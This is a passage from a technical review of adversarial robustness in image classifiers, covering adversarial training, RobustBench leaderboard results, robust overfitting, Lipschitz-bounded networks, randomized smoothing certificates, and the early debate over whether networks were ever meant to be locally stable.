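One of their examples has two positive points, (0.5, 0.25) and (0.5, 0.5), and a perturbation limit of 0.25. Ordinary training tends towards weights proportional to (2, 1), which put the boundary at an L2 distance of 0.56 from the nearer point but an L-infinity distance of only 0.42. Adversarial training tends towards (1, 0), which makes both distances 0.5. This reduces the L2 margin but increases the L-infinity margin, which the adversarial training objective protects.

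Earlier proofs required step sizes that shrink exponentially with the square root of the dimension, whereas this one allows any constant step size. But convergence is very slow. On the two-point example, the distance between the current direction and its limit eventually shrinks like ln(ln t)/ln t, where t is the number of steps. That ratio is 0.19 after a million steps and still 0.12 after a trillion. Feng and Paudice also prove that, for any ε and any number of steps, there is a separable dataset on which the loss is still well above its minimum after that many steps. The guarantee in the limit may therefore not describe a real training run well.

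When ReLU networks are trained in the ordinary way, gradient descent enlarges a margin relative to the weights, which can leave the boundary close to the examples. Adversarial training instead includes a distance in input space in its objective. For deep networks, though, Feng and Paudice report experiments on the curvature of the loss but no theorem about margins, so researchers have to test how stable adversarially trained networks are.

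### Robust accuracy on the public leaderboards

*RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, ranks published networks by robust accuracy. It tests every network with AutoAttack and also records the lowest robust accuracy that any other attack has achieved. It generally accepts only networks with usable gradients, no randomness and no optimisation loop inside the prediction, because defences that don't meet these requirements often only make adversarial examples harder to find.

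On RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list, an adversarially trained network from 2018 has 87.14% ordinary accuracy and 44.04% robust accuracy at an L-infinity distance of 8/255. An ordinarily trained network there has 94.78% ordinary accuracy and 0.0% robust accuracy. Bunzel's VanillaBench compares 186 RobustBench entries with ordinary networks. Its most robust network has 93.6% ordinary accuracy and 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack.

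A stronger attack has since reduced the record-holding network's robust accuracy to 73.10%, according to RobustBench. That network is an adversarially trained one with an added operation, MeanSparse, that removes small variations in its internal features. The attack used a smooth substitute for this operation when computing gradients. The same network without MeanSparse has 93.68% ordinary accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy, so it now leads the list, which has no entry dated after 2024. MeanSparse had seemed to raise robust accuracy by 1.6 points, but under the stronger attack the network is 0.6 points worse with it than without it. The same happened on the RobustBench list for CIFAR-100, a collection like CIFAR-10 but with 100 categories. MeanSparse seemed to raise robust accuracy there from 42.67% to 44.78%, but the stronger attack reduced it to 42.25%.

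The leading CIFAR-10 network misclassifies 6.3% of unaltered test pictures. Attacks limited to changes of at most eight brightness steps raise its error rate to 26.3%, which means they succeed on about one in five of the pictures it first labels correctly.

The table gives the best robust accuracy known on each RobustBench track, as listed by Croce and colleagues. It also gives Bunzel's estimates of how much lower ordinary accuracy is, on average, in robust networks than in ordinary networks of exactly the same architecture.

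| Collection and distance limit | Best robust accuracy | Ordinary accuracy of the same network | Average accuracy cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 73.71% | 93.68% | 7.9 points (41 networks) |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 84.97% | 95.54% | 4.0 points (9 networks) |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 42.66% | 75.22% | 14.0 points (10 networks) |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 59.68% | 78.62% | 8.5 points (30 networks) |

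Only 90 of the 186 networks have an exact match. When Bunzel adds networks whose closest match is a related architecture, the average accuracy gap on CIFAR-100 rises to 17.5 points, while the CIFAR-10 averages fall slightly. The gaps are larger against the best ordinary network of any design. The ten most robust networks on each track trail it by an average of 5.9 and 5.7 points on the two CIFAR-10 tracks, 21.2 on CIFAR-100 and 13.1 on ImageNet.

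These averages do not isolate the effect of the training objective. The ordinary accuracies come from published results with various training recipes, and some of the robust networks trained on far more data. The leading CIFAR-10 network used 300 million synthetic images on top of the usual training set. Extra data can also raise ordinary accuracy, so the loss of accuracy with equal data may be larger than the table suggests. However, one robust ImageNet network was 0.39 points more accurate than its ordinary counterpart, so adversarial training does not always reduce accuracy. This fits the evidence from Yang and colleagues that the classes lie far enough apart for one classifier to be both accurate and stable.

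Some researchers recover accuracy by combining an ordinary network with a robust one. One such combination on the CIFAR-10 list reaches 95.19% ordinary accuracy, but its robust accuracy is 69.71%, four points below the leader's.

### What a failed attack leaves open

An attack can miss errors, so the share of test pictures that a network still classifies correctly under attack is an upper bound on its robust accuracy, and this share can only fall as attacks improve.

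The upper bound that an attack gives on robust accuracy can be very loose. In the PRBench experiments, a network trained to reduce its highest losses under random noise had 41.79% accuracy against ten steps of PGD, 33.45% against twenty steps, and 0.0% against an attack based on Carlini and Wagner's method. Adversarially trained networks usually lose much less accuracy when the attack changes, but the drop can still be large. One network in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, trained with the paper's own one-step method, scored 51.31% against 50 steps of PGD and 42.43% against AutoAttack.

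AutoAttack can also be too weak. A CIFAR-10 network with layers based on differential equations on top of an adversarially trained network withstood it on 71.28% of test pictures. When attackers created altered pictures using the underlying network and gave them to the modified one, its robust accuracy fell to 64.20%. The underlying network kept 66.56% under the best attack on it, so the modified network's apparent advantage disappeared. Another defence on the list fell from 18.50% to 7.40% when attackers used more restarts. These cases are a good reason for RobustBench to keep AutoAttack's result and the best known result in separate columns.

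A lower bound on robust accuracy requires a proof, since an attack gives only an upper bound. For one small network on the list, the two bounds are close, at 32.24% and 32.64%, but the network's ordinary accuracy is only 44.73%.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) objects that AutoAttack is too strong to rank ordinarily trained networks, because it leaves nearly all of them with less than 10% accuracy. The paper uses a milder combination of attacks instead. It also cites criticism that AutoAttack changes pictures enough for a detector to notice, and that its results depend on image resolution. Detection matters for defending a system, but it does not make the network locally stable, because the definition covers every point within the limit, including those a detector would flag.

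Robust accuracy also depends on the chosen perturbation limit. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports AutoAttack results for a standard PGD-trained network on CIFAR-10. Its robust accuracy is 46.95% at 8/255, 33.30% at 12/255, 22.29% at 16/255 and 11.48% at 32/255. Yang and colleagues measured a gap between CIFAR-10 classes that leaves room for a radius of about 27/255 around every training picture, so most of the errors at 16/255 are not forced by pictures of different classes lying too close together.

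### Stable around training pictures, less so around test pictures

Adversarial training can make a network stable around its training pictures without making it equally stable around new pictures of the same kinds of object. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, trained a wide network on CIFAR-10 until PGD could find hardly any errors near the training pictures. On test pictures, its ordinary accuracy was about 87%, but its robust accuracy was only 47%, about 50 points lower than on the training pictures. The gap was small on MNIST, where robust test accuracy reached about 90%.

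PRBench shows that the gap persists in more recent experiments. A PGD-trained ResNet18 classified 49.46% of CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly under 20 steps of PGD, 25 points below its result on training pictures. Other versions of adversarial training narrow the gap by penalising differences between the network's outputs on a picture and on its altered copy. One of them, adversarial logit pairing, had a gap of only 8.4 points. The gap was smaller partly because the network fit the training set less well, with a robust accuracy of about 62.5% instead of 74.5%, but its robust accuracy on test pictures also rose to 54.08%. Its ordinary accuracy was 73.98%, almost ten points below that of the PGD-trained network.

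The gap can also widen during training. In 2020, Rice, Wong and Kolter drew attention to this pattern, now known as robust overfitting. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) illustrates it with a ResNet18 trained on ten-step PGD examples. The training schedule cut the size of the weight updates after 100 passes through the data. Robust test accuracy jumped immediately afterwards, then fell significantly as training continued. The simplest response is to keep the weights from the peak, but finding the peak requires a separate set of pictures. The same work reports that reformulating the training problem to give the attacker and the network different objectives removed the decline.

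This is unusual for image networks. Schmidt and colleagues point out that well-tuned convolutional networks seldom overfit much on the standard datasets when only ordinary accuracy is measured. Stability may require a larger training set than accuracy does.

### Why stability can take more examples

Schmidt and colleagues prove this for two Gaussian classes with means θ* and −θ*, where θ* has length √d and d is the number of input dimensions. Each coordinate has independent noise with standard deviation σ, which can be as large as a constant times the fourth root of d. A single labelled example is enough for an ordinary error rate below 1%, but the number of examples needed for stability against a fixed L-infinity change grows roughly like √d.

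One training example can be enough for accuracy but not for stability. For example, let d be 10,000 and σ be 5, and let every coordinate of θ* be 1 or −1. If the weight vector w is one training example multiplied by its label, a new positive example gets a score of about 10,000, with a standard deviation of about 2,550, so the classifier is right more than 99.9% of the time.

Most of w is noise copied from the training example. The absolute values of its weights add up to about 40,700, so changing every input number by 0.25 in the worst direction lowers the score by about 10,200 and makes the classifier wrong about half the time. With the true class average θ* as the weight vector, the same change would lower the score by only 2,500 and cause almost no errors.

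The noise in the weights barely affects ordinary accuracy because it is unrelated to the noise in new examples, so most of it cancels when the classifier adds up 10,000 products. An attacker can choose the sign of every change to match the weights, so nothing cancels. More training examples help by averaging out the noise in the weights. With four examples, it is half as large, and the classifier is right more than 99.9% of the time even under attack.

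The number of examples required grows with the dimension d. The averaging method needs on the order of ε²√d examples once ε is large enough that one example no longer suffices. Schmidt and colleagues also prove that every learning algorithm needs at least about ε²√d/log d. With fewer, the expected robust error is close to 50%, no better than always giving the same answer. A better network or training method cannot get around this limit, because the examples do not contain enough information about θ*.

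The result depends on the distribution. In a second model, every input number is exactly 1 or −1, and each class has a typical pattern with many randomly flipped entries. Linear classifiers again need many more examples for stability than for accuracy. But a classifier that first rounds each input to 1 or −1 undoes any change smaller than 1, so it needs no extra examples. MNIST pixels are mostly close to black or white, and adding such a rounding layer to an ordinary MNIST network gave nearly the best robustness then known at a distance of 0.1. This probably explains part of the difference between MNIST and CIFAR-10.

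Photographs do not follow a Gaussian distribution, and Schmidt and colleagues claim only that a shortage of data explains some of the difficulty. Results from later networks support this claim. Two networks on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard come from the same paper and have the same architecture, but one was trained on extra data. That network has a robust accuracy of 65.87%, compared with 57.14% for the other, and an ordinary accuracy of 91.10%, compared with 85.29%. However, the leading network, trained with 300 million synthetic images, 6,000 times the size of the original training set, still falls far short of being stable on every test picture. Synthetic images may be a poor substitute for new photographs, so this result does not show how much more real photographs would help.

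### Random noise after adversarial training

Adversarial training also improves stability under random changes, but the improvement is less general than PRBench's scores suggest, because they count only pictures that the network labels correctly before any noise is added. The table gives these scores for three ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10. It also gives the share of *all* test pictures that each network would label correctly both before and after the noise, which is its ordinary accuracy multiplied by its PRBench score.

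| | Ordinary training | Training with uniform noise | PGD training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accuracy | 94.85% | 94.17% | 83.83% |
| AutoAttack | 0.0% | 0.0% | 46.34% |
| Noise up to 0.03, correct pictures only | 97.64% | 99.12% | 99.63% |
| Noise up to 0.03, all pictures | 92.6% | 93.3% | 83.5% |
| Noise up to 0.12, correct pictures only | 47.07% | 70.48% | 94.85% |
| Noise up to 0.12, all pictures | 44.6% | 66.4% | 79.5% |

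At a perturbation limit of 0.03, close to the usual 8/255, the ordinary network shows the same contrast between random and adversarial perturbations that Robey and colleagues found. PGD training raises the AutoAttack score from zero to 46.34%, but it can raise the random-noise score by at most two points. Training on noisy images improves the random-noise score but leaves the AutoAttack score at zero.

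Zhang and colleagues suggest that there may be little practical need for training methods aimed at random noise, since adversarial training already improves stability under it. The results for all pictures weaken that suggestion. At a noise level of 0.03, the PGD-trained network is correct less often than the ordinary one because it misclassifies so many unaltered pictures, though it does much better than the ordinary one at 0.12. A network trained on Gaussian noise is about 92.8% accurate at 0.03 and matches the PGD-trained network at 0.12, with 79.6%. But when the test noise at 0.12 is Gaussian instead of uniform, its accuracy is about 65.8%, compared with 76.7% for the PGD-trained network. For someone worried only about faint sensor noise, training with noise takes less computation and gives higher accuracy in these tests, while PGD training can hold up better when the noise is strong.

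Zhang and colleagues exclude misclassified pictures because a network that is reliably wrong is not robust in any useful sense. They say that Robey and colleagues' code wrongly includes such pictures when it counts how many are stable under most random changes. Excluding them makes sense for measuring how stable the correct answers are, but when networks differ by ten points in ordinary accuracy, leaving out their mistakes can reverse their ranking.

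Stability within a small L-infinity distance need not extend to larger natural changes either. Croce and colleagues tested four networks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures with heavy artificial fog. The ordinary network was right on 74.4% of them, and the three adversarially trained networks on 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0%. Adversarial training does help on average across many kinds of corruption, but fog changes whole regions of a picture by far more than 8/255, and the training objective doesn't cover changes that large.

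## Networks with a proved radius of stability

A better attack can lower a robust accuracy measured by running attacks, but no attack can shrink a certified radius, because it has been proved. The two main ways to obtain such a radius for large networks are to limit how fast the network's scores change as the picture changes, and to classify many noisy copies of each picture and take the most common label.

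*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) stresses that being stable and being provably stable are separate properties. An adversarially trained network may resist every small change to a picture even though nobody can prove it. A linear classifier's radius can always be calculated exactly, but it may be tiny. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test pictures that the classifier labels correctly with a proved radius of at least ε. Certified accuracy is a lower bound on robust accuracy.

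### From a lead in score to a radius

Let F(x) be the list of scores that a network gives to a picture x, and suppose that F has a Lipschitz constant of at most L in L2 distance:

‖F(x + δ) − F(x)‖ ≤ L × ‖δ‖.

Let y be the class with the highest score at x, and let m be its lead over the runner-up. The label can change only if some rival class j catches up with y. The lead of y over j is the dot product of F with a list that has 1 in position y, −1 in position j and 0 everywhere else. That list has length √2, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality a change δ reduces the lead by at most √2 × L × ‖δ‖. The label therefore stays the same whenever

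‖δ‖ < m / (√2 × L).

The factor √2 covers the worst case, in which the change lowers the top score and raises the rival's score by the same amount. This is the earlier m/L rule, except that L now bounds how fast the whole list of scores can change, and the lead can change up to √2 times as fast as that.

Suppose a network with L = 1 gives "cat" a score of 1.9, "dog" 1.2 and every other class a lower score. The lead is 0.7, so the certified radius is 0.7/1.41, or about 0.49. A change of that length could shift one colour value of one pixel by about half the brightness range, or all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture by about two steps each on the 255-step scale.

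A large lead guarantees only a small radius of stability if L is large. Brau and colleagues plot the lead around one CIFAR-10 picture for two networks. ResNet-56, an ordinary network, has a lead of 10.2 at the picture itself, but the lead falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A network with L = 1 has a certified radius of about 0.24 at the same picture, which corresponds to a lead of only 0.34.

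The proof needs L to hold only within the ball of changes being considered. This local constant can be much smaller than the global one, but it is very hard to compute for a large network. Wu and Yu, in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness*, estimated it from the steepest slope at 51,200 random points in the ball. This gives an estimated margin but no certificate, because random points can miss the steepest place, just as random noise misses adversarial examples.

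### Keeping the constant small

The product of the layers' individual constants is always a valid L, but for AlexNet it was far too large to be useful. In *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) chose a target radius c and, during training, added √2 × c × L to the score of every wrong class. The loss could then be low only if the correct class led by more than that amount, so training could lower the loss by increasing the lead or by reducing L.

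The method needs a fresh estimate of L after every update. Tsuzuku and colleagues used power iteration, which repeatedly passes a vector through a layer and back until it points in the direction the layer stretches most. The weights change little between updates, so one repetition per update is enough. This takes about as much computation as one extra training picture per batch.

An ordinary version of a small network had a median certified radius of 0.012. Lipschitz-margin training raised it to 1.02, slightly more than 0.97, the median distance at which an attack fooled the ordinary version. Much of the gain came from a tighter bound. The calculated L was about 40 times the steepest slope the researchers could find in the ordinary network, but only 1.4 times the steepest slope they could find in the new one.

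The method was less effective on a 16-layer network trained on SVHN, the collection of house-number images. The median certified radius was 0.029, and ordinary accuracy fell from 98.3% to 96.4%. With a slightly altered design and a higher target, the median radius rose above 0.08, but accuracy dropped to 86%.

Later designs fix the constant of every layer at 1, so the product is also 1 at any depth. They rely mainly on orthogonal weight matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length. Because these matrices stretch no direction more than another, the product bound is much tighter than it was for AlexNet. Brau and colleagues describe three ways to keep the weights orthogonal or nearly orthogonal.

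One is to add a penalty to the loss that grows as a weight matrix W departs from orthogonality:

(β/2) × ‖WᵀW − I‖²,

where I is the identity matrix and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty competes with the ordinary loss, so the weights end up only close to orthogonal.

A second way is to train a table of unrestricted numbers θ and convert it into an orthogonal matrix each time the network runs. One conversion is the matrix exponential exp(θ − θᵀ). In two dimensions, θ − θᵀ contains a single free number, and the exponential is a rotation by that many radians, which cannot lengthen a change whatever the number is. The drawback is that every layer must repeat the conversion throughout training.

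The third way starts with orthogonal matrices and makes each update a small rotation. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) use this method in *LipNeXt* to train networks with up to two billion weights. Because each rotation is small, they can usually replace the matrix exponential with the first few terms of its series, such as I + A + A²/2. Once per pass through the data, they reset each matrix to the nearest orthogonal one to remove the accumulated error.

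Other parts of the network must also avoid stretching. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution on a single channel preserves all distances only if it just shifts the picture, possibly changing its sign. They therefore replace convolutions with a step that shifts some channels by one position. In place of ReLU, they take the absolute value of most channels, which keeps the size of negative values that ReLU would discard. Attention, the central operation in transformer networks, is a harder case because it multiplies the input by weights that depend on the input, so its slope has no upper limit. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

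A classifier with a limited L can still be accurate. Yang and colleagues based theirs on the distances from a picture to whole classes, which change no faster than the picture does and classify separated data perfectly. Learning such scores from a limited sample is harder. When Hu and colleagues added generated pictures to the CIFAR-10 training set, the certified accuracy of one network at a radius of 108/255 rose from 43.3% to 54.9%. Brau and colleagues cite a separate measurement on CIFAR-10 in which doubling the training set added about five points. Both results fit Schmidt and colleagues' argument that stability requires more examples than accuracy.

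### A vote among noisy copies

Randomized smoothing builds a new classifier g from any classifier f, called the base classifier, without limiting f's Lipschitz constant. g labels a picture x with the class that f is most likely to return when independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to every number in x. Earlier researchers had proved that g is stable within some radius, but their radii were smaller than necessary. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved the largest radius that can be guaranteed from f's class probabilities under this noise.

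Let p_A be the probability that f gives a noisy copy the winning class, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. Write Φ⁻¹(p) for the value that a standard Gaussian variable stays below with probability p. The label that g gives cannot change within an L2 distance of

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, Φ⁻¹(p_A) is 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(p_B) is −2.33, so R is 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16.

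The proof is easiest to follow with two classes. Moving the picture by δ moves the cloud of noisy copies by δ, and the label changes only if the winner's share of the cloud falls to 50%. Of all the base classifiers that give the winner a share p_A at x, the one for which that share falls fastest has a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. The noise has a standard deviation of σ along δ, so this boundary must lie σ × Φ⁻¹(p_A) from x for a share p_A of the copies to fall on the winner's side. The picture has to move that far before the share reaches 50%. With two classes, Φ⁻¹(p_B) equals −Φ⁻¹(p_A), so this distance equals the radius R.

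This is the calculation Ford and colleagues made for a flat boundary. It gives only an estimate for an ordinary network, but it is a theorem for the smoothed classifier, because a flat boundary is the worst case. The base network may still have an error at a distance of 0.1 from the picture, but a small pocket of errors accounts for only a small share of the votes. Cohen and colleagues also proved that no larger radius can be guaranteed from the votes alone, because for any change longer than R, some base classifier with the same vote shares at x would make g change its label.

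Smoothing is another way to limit a Lipschitz constant. If q(x) is the share of noisy copies of x that the base classifier assigns to a given class, then Φ⁻¹(q(x)) changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance, for any base classifier. The difference Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) therefore changes by at most 2/σ per unit, and dividing it by 2/σ gives the radius R.

More noise makes R larger for the same vote shares, but it also makes the pictures harder to recognise. At σ = 0.5, the noise added to a CIFAR-10 picture typically has a length of about 28, which is about 24 times the radius in the example. An ordinary network is not trained on such pictures, so Cohen and colleagues trained the base classifier on noisy ones.

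A newer approach uses a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into pictures, to remove the noise before classification. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) combines such a model with a ready-made ImageNet classifier that is 88.6% accurate on clean pictures. The denoiser makes mistakes, so *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) trains the classifier to tolerate them. It reports the best L2 certified accuracy to that date on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

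### Sampling, confidence and cost

Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a neural network, so the certificate relies on sampling. Cohen and colleagues first classified 100 noisy copies to guess the winning class, then classified 100,000 fresh copies and counted how many received that class. They used the count to compute a lower confidence limit for p_A, which had at most a 0.1% chance of being too high, and used one minus this limit for p_B. The procedure returned the class and the radius if the lower limit was above 50%, and otherwise gave no answer.

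In the example with σ = 0.5, suppose that 99% of the 100,000 copies receive the winning class. The lower limit for p_A is then about 98.9%, so the certified radius is 1.14 instead of 1.16. With 1,000 copies and the same 99% share, the radius would be about 0.99.

The sample size also caps the certified radius. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, the lower limit is 99.993%, so no picture can have a certified radius above 3.81σ, or about 1.9 when σ is 0.5. This maximum rises very slowly as the sample grows.

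The 0.1% failure rate applies to each picture, so 10,000 certified pictures would include up to ten false certificates on average. Hu and colleagues consider this unsuitable for security-critical uses and say that a lower rate would take many more copies. Their second claim seems overstated, because with the same 100,000 copies, a failure rate of one in a million would lower the ceiling only from 3.81σ to 3.64σ. Cohen and colleagues also found that certified accuracy was not very sensitive to the failure rate.

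Computing time is the more serious problem. Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds to certify one CIFAR-10 picture and 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet picture, and they certified only 500 ImageNet test pictures. Labelling an ImageNet picture without computing a radius took only 0.15 seconds with 100 noisy copies, but the procedure declined to answer for 12% of pictures.

Five years later, *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) still named the time needed for prediction and certification as the main weakness of randomized smoothing. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports certification nearly ten times faster, using a linear approximation of the network near each picture to work out the effect of the noise. A Lipschitz-bounded network produces both the label and the certified radius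 in one ordinary pass, without sampling.

### Verifying a network after training

Formal verification aims to determine whether any change to a picture within a distance ε alters the label a trained network gives it. An exact method either proves that none does or produces a counterexample. For ReLU networks, this problem is NP-complete, and the running time of every known exact method can grow exponentially with the size of the network, because each ReLU unit can be on or off and in the worst case the method must consider a huge number of combinations. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues wrote that exact methods could handle networks with up to about 100,000 activations, and only if the networks had been trained to be easier to verify, which limited what they could learn. Brau and colleagues still consider exact verification impractical for real-time use on networks of a useful size.

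Relaxed methods instead compute a region that is certain to contain every output the allowed changes can produce. If the correct class has the highest score throughout the region, the network is stable at that picture. If not, the result is "unknown", because the region may include outputs that never occur. For example, if two units always have the same value, between 0 and 1, their difference is always zero. A method that tracks each unit's range separately can only place the difference between −1 and 1. Such errors can build up from layer to layer. Relaxed methods are faster than exact ones, but Brau and colleagues judge them still too slow for real-time systems.

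### Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

The table compares the best Lipschitz-bounded networks of Hu and colleagues with the smoothed ImageNet classifiers of Cohen and colleagues. All radii are L2 distances.

| Collection | Method | Radius | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Lipschitz-bounded, 2026 | 36/255 (0.14) | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Lipschitz-bounded, 2026 | 72/255 (0.28) | 92.7% | 68.6% |
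| CIFAR-10 | Lipschitz-bounded, 2026 | 108/255 (0.42) | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| ImageNet | Lipschitz-bounded, 2026 | 36/255 (0.14) | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | Lipschitz-bounded, 2026 | 1.0 | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| ImageNet | Smoothing, 2019 | 0.5 | 67% | 49% |
| ImageNet | Smoothing, 2019 | 1.0 | 57% | 37% |
| ImageNet | Smoothing, 2019 | 3.0 | 44% | 12% |

The CIFAR-10 rows all describe one network, which was trained with generated images. The two Lipschitz-bounded results for ImageNet come from separate networks, each trained for a different radius.

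On ImageNet, smoothing in 2019 achieved higher certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 than Lipschitz-bounded networks do in 2026 at the smaller radius of 0.14. The smoothing results come from only 500 test pictures, so by Hoeffding's inequality they could be off by about six points, but the gap is larger than that. Denoising has since improved on these smoothing results.

Lipschitz-bounded networks have improved somewhat with size. BRONet, a 2025 network with 86 million weights, had a certified accuracy of 37.6% on ImageNet at a radius of 36/255, or 40.7% with generated training pictures. The two-billion-weight network reached 41.2% without generated pictures, and its ordinary accuracy was almost five points higher than the better BRONet's.

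Certified accuracy is also well below accuracy under known attacks. The most robust CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench withstands known attacks on 84.97% of test pictures at an L2 distance of 0.5, whereas the certified figure is 55.8% at the shorter distance of 0.42. The gap may exist partly because networks are stable around some pictures where no one has proved it, and partly because a network gives up some accuracy to make a proof possible.

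### Limits of a certificate

A certificate proves that the network's label stays the same within the proved radius, but that label may be wrong. The Lipschitz-bounded network with the highest certified accuracy on ImageNet mislabels 43% of unaltered test pictures, and it can certify a wrong label. Researchers can exclude these cases from certified accuracy because they know the true labels of the test pictures, but a user with a new picture doesn't know its true label.

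A certificate also holds for a particular measure of distance. An L2 radius of 0.5 around a CIFAR-10 picture guarantees stability when every colour value changes by up to 2.3 brightness steps. Covering the usual L-infinity limit of eight steps per value would require an L2 radius of 1.74. On a standard ImageNet picture, which has 150,528 values, an L2 radius of 1 covers changes of less than one step to every value. Other kinds of noise give certificates for other distances. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* lists an earlier method that used uniform noise to certify 69.8% of CIFAR-10 pictures within an L1 distance (the sum of the absolute changes) of 0.5. A small rotation or a patch of fog does not count as a small change under any of these distances.

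Each radius applies to only one input. Certified accuracy on a test set is an average with the usual sampling error, and it doesn't guarantee anything about a new picture, whose radius may be close to zero. The user can compute the new picture's radius, even if someone has already altered the picture. If the altered picture has a certified radius of 0.5 and the alteration was no larger than 0.5, the smoothed classifier must give the original the same label. An attacker can still move a picture close to the smoothed classifier's boundary, where the vote is nearly tied and the procedure often returns no label.

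The proofs assume exact arithmetic and a correct value of L, but computers round their results. Power iteration approaches a layer's constant from below, so stopping it early gives too small an L and too large a radius. Small errors can also multiply across layers. If 64 weight matrices each had a largest singular value of 1.001 instead of 1, the product would be 1.066, and the stated radius could be more than 6% too large.

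Brau and colleagues describe an audit that found exploitable flaws in the program for GloRo, a published method for building certified networks. In one demonstration, the program certified 98.42% of MNIST test digits at an L2 radius of 1.58, although attacks succeeded within that distance. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) found false certificates even from a formally verified program that used exact arithmetic, because the network it certified rounded its calculations. Someone who controlled the weights could produce such certificates for ordinary test pictures at standard distances. Murray's remedy is to bound how much rounding can change the network's scores anywhere within the radius and allow for that amount in the certificate.

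## Whether a local guarantee was ever promised

A certified network has been proven stable around a particular picture. The networks of 2013 had no such proof, only a low test error, but many researchers were still surprised when the networks failed right next to ordinary pictures. Some considered this a fault in the networks because they thought a good image classifier should be stable. Others replied that the networks were not broken, because ordinary training had never guaranteed stability.

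### Reasons to expect stability

A tiny change to the pixels does not alter what a picture shows, so the correct label stays the same and a classifier that returns a different one is wrong. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) therefore judges adversarial errors against correct behaviour rather than human perception, since people also misjudge pictures. He would like to test classifiers on every possible input, but labelling inputs by hand is slow and expensive, so researchers copy the label of a known picture to the points around it. The distance limit should be as large as it can be without changing the class, whether or not people can see the change.

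Older methods also set a precedent for local guarantees. Szegedy and colleagues noted that many kernel methods rely on smoothness, and an SVM with a Gaussian kernel has a proved radius around its training examples within which its predictions don't change. That radius comes from the kernel and the margin, not from the SVM's accuracy on new pictures.

People are the other precedent. In *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, a post for the website KDnuggets, Goodfellow argues that it must be possible to label adversarial examples correctly because people are not confused by them. He adds that these examples usually fool many models at once, so if human brains made the same kind of mistake, the altered pictures would look like optical illusions to us. He later co-authored *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), which qualifies this argument somewhat.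 But the gaps that Yang and colleagues measured between image classes also suggest that a stable and accurate classifier exists.

### Reasons to think that nothing was broken

Shalizi presented the opposite view, as a speculative thought, to a reading group at Carnegie Mellon University in November 2014. In *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers*, he points out that the distribution a network trains on puts equal weight on each training picture and none anywhere else. There are big gaps around every picture, so training on this distribution "doesn't care about small-scale continuity". On this view, a network that fails right next to a training picture is still doing what its designers trained it to do.

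The gaps are certainly real, since a CIFAR-10 photograph is typically about fifteen times the usual L-infinity limit away from its nearest neighbour in the training set. (The slides also say that ten million pictures is far fewer than the number of input dimensions. That is wrong for these networks, since AlexNet has 150,528 inputs, but the argument only needs the pictures to be far apart.)

An audience member suggested that existing results on the stability of learning methods might help. Shalizi replied that those results concern how much the risk changes when one training example changes. Risk is an average, so it can stay almost the same even when the classifier changes its answer at many individual points.

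His argument explains why nobody could count on stability, but not why the boundary ends up so close to the pictures. How a classifier behaves in the gaps between pictures depends on the learning method. A nearest-neighbour classifier that learns from the same pictures is stable around every one.

Zachary Lipton, then a doctoral student, argued in a 2015 KDnuggets essay, *(Deep Learning's Deep Flaws)'s Deep Flaws*, that the findings are shocking only to someone who expects neural networks to show human-like cognition. He also argued that almost every learning algorithm has the same weakness. Setting one input very high or very low can fool a logistic regression that has thousands of inputs, and switching a single yes-or-no input can fool a decision tree. Some of these simpler models have theoretical guarantees, but those guarantees do not prevent such errors.

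The comparison is loose because changing one input to an extreme value is not a small change in L-infinity distance. Lipton acknowledges part of this when he says that pixel values, unlike many other inputs, have fixed limits. A separate KDnuggets article, *Deep Learning and the Triumph of Empiricism* (2015), makes the broader point that many of the most successful learning algorithms offer no theoretical guarantees.

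After Goodfellow commented on Lipton's essay, the editor of KDnuggets invited him to write a post. Both consider the weakness widespread. Goodfellow reports that he and his colleagues found adversarial examples for every model they tested, including nearest-neighbour classifiers, and that deep networks with adversarial training resisted them best. They disagree about how dangerous the weakness is. Lipton thought an attacker would need access to the model, which a spammer is unlikely to have. Goodfellow answers that an attacker can train a substitute model and use the examples that fool it.

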